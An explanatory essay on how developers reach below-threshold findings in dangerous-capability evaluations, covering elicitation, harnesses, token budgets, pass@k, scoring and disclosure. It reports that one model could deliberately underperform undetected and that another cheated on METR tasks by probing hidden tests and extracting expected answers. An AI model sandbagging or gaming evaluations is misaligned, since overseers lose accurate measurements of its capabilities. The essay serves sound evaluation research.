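# Developer control over the evaluations behind below-threshold findings

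## What is a below-threshold finding, and how is one produced?

Leading AI developers test new models before release for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or automating AI research. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' published policies on such testing. Nine of the companies set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. A below-threshold finding is a developer's conclusion, after testing a model, that the model has not reached the threshold. The developer can then release the model without those stronger safeguards and may pass the finding on to a regulator.

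Most thresholds are described in words, without numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two levels in each, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat. It is Critical, in wording reproduced by METR, if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can engineer a threat from start to finish without human involvement. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

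Nobody can test such a finding directly, since that would mean letting someone try to build the weapon. Developers instead run evaluations, which are scored sets of tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. The score depends on how hard the testers work to get the model's best performance. This work is called elicitation, and it includes prompts, tools, computing budget, repeated attempts and sometimes further training. Much of it goes into the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory, retries and instructions. Without a harness, a model can describe an attack on a web browser but cannot run one. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities.

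### From threat model to verdict

For example, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, was High in biology but not Critical. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report OpenAI published alongside the model, documents this finding in detail.

The work starts with a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about. OpenAI's staff write it, and its internal Safety Advisory Group approves it. For the Critical level, they reasoned that an expert trying to create a novel pathogen would get stuck at several points, including coming up with the creative idea and designing the organism. The card's capability section covers this reasoning in a sentence or two.

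OpenAI then chose the tasks. It retired two of its three existing tests of biological design and added three new ones. Outside companies and academics supplied the experimental data. The data for the three new tests were unpublished, so a model could not have memorised the answers, but outsiders also cannot rerun those tests.

| Test | What the model must predict | OpenAI's cut-off | Best score given for Astra |
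|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well altered shells of a gene-delivery virus will package | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 protein function | How single mutations change the activity of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 cell entry | How readily bat coronaviruses enter cells through various mammals' receptors | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations will appear next as a virus of bacteria and a ring of bacterial DNA evolve together | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

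These tests are necessarily safe stand-ins, and all of them test design. None requires the model to think up a threat or to carry out a full engineering cycle, which the Critical threshold explicitly names. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still extending the tests to other routes to harm. Its next system card, for GPT-6.2 in November 2026, came closer to covering both tasks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the descriptions of an exploratory test in which the model invents new methods in computational biology, and of another in which it works through a simulated laboratory procedure.

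The developer also picks which version of the model to test. It has many to choose from, including snapshots from different points in training, the version it will sell, and often a helpful-only model, which lacks the training that makes the released version refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses a question scores zero on it even if it could have answered correctly, so OpenAI ran helpful-only versions on the Critical tests. The public can use only the released version, but invited testers get access to others. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists several variants built on the same underlying model, including one without any biological safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, received access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release.

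The developer's testing staff handle elicitation and run the tests. In the AAV test, Astra had 5,000 labelled examples, a computer on which it could write and run Python, and web search. In the phage test, it could also use specialised biology models. The number of attempts affects some scores, such as pass@k, which is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4 on one reverse-engineering benchmark. System cards normally list the tools the model had and sometimes give its budget, but the company normally keeps private the prompts that testers tried and dropped and the full transcripts of each attempt.

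The scoring rule can decide a verdict by itself. One of OpenAI's tests for the lower, High threshold has 60 multiple-choice questions on the unwritten know-how of laboratory work, with a cut-off of 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly but refused many questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. OpenAI published both scores, so in this case readers can see that the scoring rule moved the model from below the cut-off to above it.

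Someone must then decide what score corresponds to the threshold. OpenAI writes that setting a cut-off for its three new Critical tests "is difficult", and it calls the cut-offs preliminary. It chose them through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, along with a statistical baseline for the phage test. It publishes the cut-offs and a short account of where they came from, but not the experts' answers. This may be the step that depends most on judgment. If the experts had settled on 0.50 for the AAV test instead of 0.600, Astra would have passed it.

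OpenAI also draws the conclusion. Astra missed all four cut-offs for the Critical level, so OpenAI did not treat it as Critical. It had beaten three of the four cut-offs for the High level after the adjustment for refusals, and OpenAI treated it as High "precautionarily", adding that laboratory studies with human participants might still change that. The developer writes the report too, and decides which tests count towards the verdict. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates evaluations "used to assess" a threshold from "additional informational assessments".

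### Why "did not" is weaker than "cannot"

OpenAI's security experts had Astra try to attack a widely used browser, with web access, up to 64 subordinate agents and no hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The adapted exploit ran, which proved that the model could attack the public version.

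Irregular, a security company that OpenAI invited to test the same model, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's suite. The two results do not contradict each other, because the targets differed and Irregular's tests ran without public internet access. But if only Irregular's result had existed, a reader could easily have taken it as evidence that the model could not compromise fully hardened systems.

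Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success shows a capability exists, while a failure shows only that the model did not produce it with the harness, prompts and budget used. The score is therefore a lower bound, and testers have no principled way to tell how far the model's true ability exceeds it. Improving the harness alone has multiplied a model's score many times over. Developers do not dispute this. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound and says that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding might raise them.

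Successes need checking too. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known browser-engine flaws, but OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the figure. In one task, the model could not exploit the flaw it had been given and got in using a different published flaw that it recalled. Testers can catch this by reading the transcript or writing new tasks, and OpenAI wrote a version using only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Failures are harder to diagnose. On one of the retired biology tests, which asks which candidate proteins will bind to a target, Astra scored 0.0% where its predecessor had scored 7.6%. The newer model is unlikely to know less about proteins, but testers cannot tell from the score alone whether it lacked the ability, the prompt was misleading, or the test was faulty.

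To get from "did not" to "cannot", a developer has to assume several further things, most of which Barnett and Thiergart set out:

- The testers drew out at least as much as any attacker could. Helpful-only models and fine-tuning give testers an edge here, but only while nobody steals the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. If the worry is a model acting on its own, the bar is higher, since the model might use abilities that no tester found.
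- The tasks are good proxies. Predicting how a human protein responds to mutations has to track the ability to design a pathogen, at least roughly.
- The tests cover the routes to harm that matter, including routes that the testers did not think of.
- The model was not holding back. OpenAI reports that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on tests without detection.
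- Nothing important changes afterwards. New tools, or more training on top of the same model, can turn yesterday's failure into a success.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds under current methods. This seems logically right, but failures still provide some evidence. If a helpful-only model with good tools misses a sensible cut-off by a wide margin, it is less likely to have the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart allow something close to this for misuse. They say testers who reliably outdo attackers could in principle assess the risk, though they think current testing is far from meeting that standard. On this view, Astra's 0.45 against 0.75 in the coronavirus test should be more reassuring than its 0.528 against 0.600 in the AAV test, although how much either margin means depends on whether the cut-off is sensible.

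### Which findings matter now

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, or because safeguards would keep anyone from using that ability. Until 2025, developers relied mainly on the first argument. That year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to treat their strongest models as possibly able to help non-experts towards biological weapons. They defended releasing these models by citing filters on the models' output and security around the weights. Under-elicitation has lost most of its importance at that capability level, because the developers already assume the models may have the capability. Below-threshold findings still matter for the next capability level and for other risk areas.

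OpenAI's below-threshold findings in cybersecurity quickly stopped applying to its newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*, from December 2025, rated that model below High and predicted that later models would soon reach High. By July 2026, OpenAI had rated all three GPT-5.6 models High, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In August it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a newer model, and in September it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. "Cannot rule out" is a useful intermediate verdict because it lets a developer strengthen its safeguards before anyone has demonstrated the capability.

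AI self-improvement is going the same way. GPT-6 Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which was below the company's cut-off, and OpenAI placed it below High. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 as two models, Astra and Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's determination that both are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, and that Astra is High in self-improvement while Sol "does not reach the High threshold". OpenAI therefore still relies on below-threshold findings that Sol is below High in self-improvement and that both models are below Critical in biology. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards closely, doubts that either model should be rated Critical in biology but is not confident that they shouldn't be.

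Anthropic's position in biology is similar. It distinguishes CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2, which concern novel ones. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same ratings. By then the company had moved away from yes-or-no thresholds. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic card, describes how the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 gives more weight to an overall assessment of risk.

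Anthropic uses both kinds of argument for Claude Fable 5.1, a later model. On AI research, it relies on limited capability. It judges the model to be well below its own researchers and engineers, and external testing by METR was consistent with that. On novel weapons, it holds its judgment "with some uncertainty", and it released the model with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

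## How much does elicitation effort change the result?

Better elicitation can raise a score more than a new model does. RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks, each of which takes a human engineer several hours. On a subset of these tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset. The gap of 0.30 between the two Sonnet 3.6 scores is ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between the models. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, cites the gap as a sign of poor elicitation at Anthropic. Elicitation may not explain all of it, since Anthropic warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's, and Stein-Perlman allows that there may have been a good reason for the difference.

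The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The protocol cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have. The effect depends heavily on the technique and the task, and is sometimes close to zero.

### Harness and tools

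A model can find and fix its own mistakes if its harness runs the programs it writes and returns the output. Without such a harness, its first attempt has to be right. Stein-Perlman mentions smaller defects that also lower test scores, such as giving up too early or formatting an answer wrongly, even though an ordinary user could fix them.

Long tasks add another problem, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and an agent that works for hours can overrun it many times. Some harnesses deal with this through compaction, in which the model summarizes its work when the window is nearly full and the summary replaces the older text. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, when the harness used compaction.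 A harness without it would under-elicit the model, and the low score would look like a lack of ability.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) try to roughly estimate the effect of individual settings from published scores on a software-engineering benchmark. In their example, a weaker harness keeps 53% of the score and weaker tools keep 69%, but the model also changed in both comparisons, so neither figure isolates the setting. Their arithmetic on how small losses combine is more useful. If nine settings each keep 95% of the achievable score, and their effects are independent, 63% remains. At 90% each, 39% remains. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that real settings are not independent, because a strong one can make up for a weak one. Still, a developer could make nine choices that each look harmless and get a score far below what the model can achieve.

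In the best-known case of a harness overturning a result, Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, redid some of Meta's cyber evaluations in 2024. According to Stein-Perlman, better elicitation raised the score on one set of tests from 5% to 100%. The post does not name the models, so the two teams may have tested different ones. Stein-Perlman adds that the model did not have dangerous cyber abilities, so Meta's conclusion that it lacked them was correct, but Meta's tests were not good evidence for it.

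### Token budget

Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the short fragments of words that models read and write, that an agent may use on a task. When the agent reaches the cap, the run ends and normally counts as a failure, even if it was still making progress.

AISI has measured the effect of this cap on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how AISI counted the steps each model completed as it used up to 100 million tokens. AISI ran three models ten times each at the full budget and four others five times each. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best,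 averaged 16.

OpenAI reports in its playbook that raising the budget on AISI's ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that no model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so a developer who stopped every run at 10 million would have found that no model could complete the attack. The ranges are easier than real networks because nobody is defending them, so finishing one does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company. The lack of defenders does not make the failures at 10 million tokens more informative, though.

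AISI and Irregular, the security company that tested GPT-6 Astra, ran a related experiment on shorter tasks, described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns, and both used harnesses that let models keep track of long histories. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The samples were large enough to show this effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold.

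Outside cybersecurity, the results are mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with the same harness. Each model had ten runs per task, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. The table compares the budgets that testers usually allow with the larger budgets in this study. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the upper end.

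| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
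| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

For the two large gains, the reported spread between models is almost as big as the gain itself, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the comparison starts from the millions of tokens testers already allow, and the last few million add little. AISI found an improvement of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

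On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit, and little where it gets no feedback. If so, a tight token budget is a bigger problem for a below-threshold finding in cybersecurity than for one based on biology questions. Tests like OpenAI's for Critical biology, in which Astra could write and run code on labelled data, are probably in between.

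AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take, both on its own security tasks and on METR's software tasks. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. Any fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This is a problem for testing capability thresholds, because most of the activities they describe, such as running a full attack or doing a researcher's job, are long.

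AISI also estimates time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models, the estimate rises from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to roughly 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from a bigger budget than older ones do, so progress over the past year looks about 60% steeper when AISI measures it at 50 million tokens. A developer that keeps last year's budget is therefore likely to understate each new model's capabilities by more than the previous model's. It would also understate the improvement between them, and developers often argue that a model is safe to release because it is hardly more capable than the last one.

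Low budgets are still useful for some measurements. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness for some of its time-horizon estimates, because without the cap recent models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. AISI accepts that this setup understates what the models can do, but it makes the results comparable across models.

A developer can show whether its token budget was large enough by publishing scores at several budgets. If the score stopped rising well before the cap, more tokens would probably not have helped with that harness. If it was still rising at the cap, the reported score depends on where the developer chose to stop.

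### Number of attempts

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in a test, and its attempts are independent. With one attempt per task it scores about 10%. With ten attempts, it misses a task only if all ten fail, and the probability of that is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. It therefore solves about 65% of the tasks at least once. In general, if p is the chance of success in one attempt and k is the number of attempts:

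pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the developer sets the cut-off at 50%, this model is well below it on pass@1 and well above it on pass@10, passing it at the seventh attempt. Two developers who allow different numbers of attempts could therefore test the same model on the same tasks, report their results honestly, and reach opposite verdicts.

An average score on single attempts does not show how much repeated attempts would help. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt would solve more tasks if given ten attempts at each, but a model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest would still score 10%. Distinguishing the two requires the success rate on each task over several attempts, which a single headline figure omits.

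Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, having given its model one attempt. When it later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts, the result was about 0.72. Stein-Perlman, who reports both numbers, criticised OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 for allowing only one attempt on their own AI research tasks. Anthropic had once planned to allow ten (pass@10). It reasoned that a model which passes a task 10% of the time can probably be improved, without much trouble, until it passes far more often. On that view, pass@10 is also a forecast of what someone could get from the model with more work.

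Whether pass@k is a fair measure depends on whether the user can recognise a success. An attacker usually knows at once when a computer attack has worked, so nine failed attempts waste only time and money, but a user who gets ten different answers to a question about laboratory work may have no quick way to tell which is right.

McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers within a run and counted the task as solved if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, answers after the first added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they were not. When the researchers counted only the first or only the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models tended to reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that another model could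 often pick out the best answer, at least on some benchmarks, so users who cannot judge the answers themselves might still recover part of the gain.

### Helpful-only models and fine-tuning

Refusals can leave it unclear whether a model would have passed a test. On the laboratory know-how questions, Astra scored below OpenAI's cut-off when refusals were counted as wrong and above it when they were counted as right. Testers can mostly remove this uncertainty by using a helpful-only model and seeing which of the refused questions it gets right. That model differs slightly from the one on sale, so they should also check that the two do equally well on harmless tasks. A developer who tests only the released version can still help readers by reporting how many answers were refusals, as OpenAI recommends in its playbook.

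Testing the released version makes sense if the developer wants to know what an ordinary customer can get from the product. But it is poor evidence that the model lacks an ability, because refusal training is a safeguard, and users sometimes get around safeguards.

Fine-tuning means training the model further, usually on tasks like those in the test. It can raise a score when the model already has most of the relevant knowledge but does not use it well, perhaps because it misreads the format or responds in ways it learned earlier in training. Testing with prompts alone can miss such an ability. Missing it matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because any user can then fine-tune them. For this reason, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them, and outside experts reviewed the method.

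Fine-tuning may become more important for testing models whose developers have tried to train away a dangerous ability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, notes that Anthropic experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. A lower score after such training could mean that the ability is gone or only that the model no longer shows it. If a little fine-tuning restores the score, the model probably still had the ability.

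### What developers promise and disclose

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the company explains why its elicitation is thorough enough to match what attackers could do. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% each, and five companies scored 0%. Most frameworks also didn't cover how improvements made after training would affect an assessment. The scores measure what companies have written, which Stelling and colleagues caution may not reflect actual practice.

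OpenAI's May 2026 playbook divides evaluations by the kind of claim they support. To compare two models, testers should use the same harness and budget for both. To show what a model is capable of, they should use the strongest believable set-up, with the tools and budget that "a capable user would reasonably use". To show that safeguards hold, they should mount the strongest attack the relevant adversary could manage. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it wants the result reported as a lower bound. It also asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, so that no test relies only on a bare-bones interface.

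OpenAI wrote this guidance for outside evaluators, but it also suits OpenAI's own tests. A system card that followed it would give, for each test, the exact model and settings, the budget in tokens, time and attempts, the elicitation methods, and the reasons for thinking the set-up was strong enough.

In practice, companies' disclosure has been uneven. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute assessed what eight companies said about elicitation for their leading models against the EU Code of Practice's standard. It found descriptions of elicitation methods for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but its entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba read "Not Mentioned".

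The three developers that did report methods gave uneven detail too. Anthropic described using helpful-only versions and tools in its tests on biological and similar weapons, and said it had revised its prompts after studying failures. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card mentioned custom training, harnesses and prompts, but did not specify which tests used which technique. Outsiders therefore could not use it to check the elicitation test by test, even though OpenAI's framework scored highest of the twelve on elicitation. Google DeepMind gave run counts for some of its AI research tests, either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both total about 32 hours, which shows that DeepMind tried spending the same time on many short attempts and on fewer long ones.

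Meta had improved by July 2026, when the Institute published its next index, covering nine companies. For its model Muse Spark, Meta described the harness and reported results for a helpful-only version. It ran its most sensitive biology and chemistry tests on an isolated computing cluster without external tools and called those results a lower-bound estimate. This under-elicitation had a respectable motive, since Meta presumably wanted to keep hazardous material away from the internet. For xAI's Grok 4.1, the index lists only comparisons, human baselines and a note on the choice of questions. The Institute found no details of dangerous-capability tests from Z.ai, and no mention of such tests in biology, cybersecurity or AI research from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

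Even the fuller reports need careful reading, because companies change the settings from one test to the next. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used pass@12 on one set of security challenges and pass@1 on another. Anthropic used pass@10 on one cyber benchmark for Opus 4.7 and pass@1 on a second. It also ran the cyber tests with the model's extended reasoning switched off, though it gave the model a separate tool for thinking between steps. Switching it off may or may not have lowered Opus 4.7's scores, because more reasoning does not always help. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on cyber tests in its slower Deep Think mode than without it. The only way to know which setting is strongest is to try several, so readers can't tell from a report that gives results for just one whether a different setting would have scored higher.

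Academic researchers are no better at reporting elicitation settings. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only about 21% of the full papers they examined on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off. But academic papers rarely determine whether a model goes on sale.

A list of techniques does not show that the testers tried hard enough. "We used prompt engineering" could mean an afternoon's work or several months'. An outsider could learn more from a record of what failed. If the testers tried thirty prompts and three harnesses and the score barely changed, the low result deserves more trust than if they tried one of each. AISI has its researchers write up both the techniques that helped and those that did not, mainly to save colleagues from repeating the work. Developers could publish the same kind of record for tests near a threshold, leaving out the hazardous content.

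### How much effort is realistic?

Testers can put too much effort into elicitation. With a team of experts, a custom harness and thousands of attempts, they might find an ability that hardly any attacker could reach. A developer that acted on such a result might restrict a useful model for little benefit. OpenAI similarly says that tests of safeguards can overstate how likely or severe a problem is if the testers get too large a budget. Some laboratory conditions are also unrealistically favorable to the model. For example, few users have a harness that can reliably check whether an answer to a hard science question is correct.

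The natural response is to specify an adversary and match the elicitation effort to that adversary's means. AISI notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that testing at both high and low budgets is informative, because high-budget results indicate what well-resourced groups could achieve and low-budget results indicate how widely an ability is available. A fair test of OpenAI's High level in biology, which concerns novices, might use an ordinary interface and a modest budget, though even a novice can download a harness someone else built. A fair test of the Critical level, which concerns experts, should assume that the adversary can build a harness.

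Naming the adversary would quickly settle some disputes about token budgets, because many large budgets are cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At $10 a run, a model that succeeds one time in ten costs about $100 per success, which almost anyone who wants to commit a crime with it could afford. Irregular recommends reporting this cost per success, calculated as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It starts high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and should rise again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. Testers can look for the lowest cost per success and compare it with what the named adversary could pay.

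The objection is stronger against extreme budgets. AISI describes a test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software. Few criminals would run such a test repeatedly, but states might. Prices also keep falling, so a small group may later be able to afford a budget that only a state could afford this year. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve developer frameworks scored 10% or less on monitoring outside changes such as the falling cost of elicitation. A developer that justifies a small budget by citing attackers' limited means should therefore say when it will test again.

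For AI self-improvement thresholds, however, realism is a reason for more elicitation effort, because the relevant user is the developer. Its staff know the model better than anyone, can build whatever harness they like, and can run it thousands of times on the company's own computers. A test that gives the model one attempt and a modest budget involves much less effort than the company would use if it tried to automate its own research.

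## How can the choice of tasks, scoring and reported runs change the verdict?

Even when elicitation is thorough, the developer still decides which tasks to set, what counts as solving one, what score would be worrying, and which runs to publish. Any of these decisions can change whether a model is judged to be above or below a threshold.

### Tasks that are too hard, too easy or beside the point

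A low score is most informative on a test that is easier than the dangerous activity. If a model cannot answer textbook questions about viruses, it is unlikely to guide anyone through making one. Developers call such a test a rule-out evaluation. Anthropic likewise thought that a model that could not exploit program flaws in a set of hacking challenges was unlikely to run an attack on its own or to help experts much, according to a footnote in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*.

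A low score is much weaker evidence of safety when the test is harder than the dangerous activity. A model might fail to design a new virus but still be able to help a novice grow a known one. A developer that set only very hard tasks could therefore get accurate low scores from a model that was already dangerous.

A test also becomes saturated, and can no longer rule anything out, once models score near the top of it. This happened to LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's set of multiple-choice questions about biology research. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 2025, it wrote that it did "no longer consider" the test "a valid rule-out evaluation". Later that year, as Stein-Perlman noticed, Anthropic said only that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold. It neither repeated the earlier statement nor explained why it no longer applied.

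Anthropic may have had a reason, and Stein-Perlman acknowledges that some such unexplained changes could be justified. But if a test cannot rule out danger in one model, a similar result from a more capable successor should not reassure anyone. The omission mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4 than for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards anyway but judged that Sonnet 4 did not need them. LAB-Bench was only one of several tests behind that judgment.

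Dropping a saturated test is reasonable, since it can't measure further progress. But a developer who replaces every passed test with a harder one will always have new failures to report, however capable its models become. Readers can guard against this if the developer says what it used to infer from a pass on the old test. Dropping a test doesn't always favour the developer, though. One of the biology tests OpenAI retired was the one on which GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%, so OpenAI gave up a low score it could have cited.

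Some widely used tests are only loosely related to the threshold. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, looked at the biology tests of eight companies for Epoch AI, a research group. The three public benchmarks they saw most often were LAB-Bench, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. FutureHouse did not design LAB-Bench to measure dangerous abilities. In one part, the model has to find errors that the question writers put into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. WMDP consists mostly of quiz-like questions about hazardous knowledge, and its creators intended it partly for research on making models forget such knowledge.

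Ho and Berg thought the virology test was the most informative of the three, because it covers the practical troubleshooting that virologists usually learn on the job. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A model that scored 40% would have nearly doubled that, but its score would look weak to a reader who did not know the experts' average. By June 2025 the virology test was the only one of the three that models had not largely saturated.

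Sceptics of AI-enabled biological weapons argue that a high score on written questions may also overstate the danger, because making a virus takes manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory, and the questions test neither. Ho and Berg take this seriously but doubt that manual skill is as decisive as some sceptics believe. They suggest studies in real laboratories, though these would still be imperfect. Supplying all the equipment removes an obstacle that an attacker would face, while a short study gives participants less time than a determined attacker would take.

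The number of tests also varies. Anthropic reported ten biology evaluations for Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Companies rarely run one another's private tests, so Ho and Berg could not say how o4-mini would have done on Anthropic's, even though they considered the two companies' models about equally capable. A model may therefore get a more reassuring verdict just because its developer ran fewer tests.

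### How should a tester score cheating?

A model cheats on a test when it gets credit by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking its rules. Testers must decide how to score the attempt, and their decision can matter more than any difference between models. The clearest examples come from METR, an outside evaluator that published the alternatives to its scoring choices. A developer that scores its own tests faces the same choices but doesn't have to publish the alternatives.

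METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, and usually measures how long each takes a skilled person. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which its chance of success is one half.

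In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same harness. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade it. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
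|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and the highest at nearly seven working weeks. The gap is this wide because METR's longest tasks take a human about a day. If cheating counts as success, the model does so well on the long tasks that the curve is still above one half at the longest ones, so the calculation places h far beyond any task that METR set. If METR excludes the cheating attempts, it has no data for several of the long tasks, so the middle interval is very wide.

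METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

METR concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Its own measurement was unusable, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on the developer's numbers.

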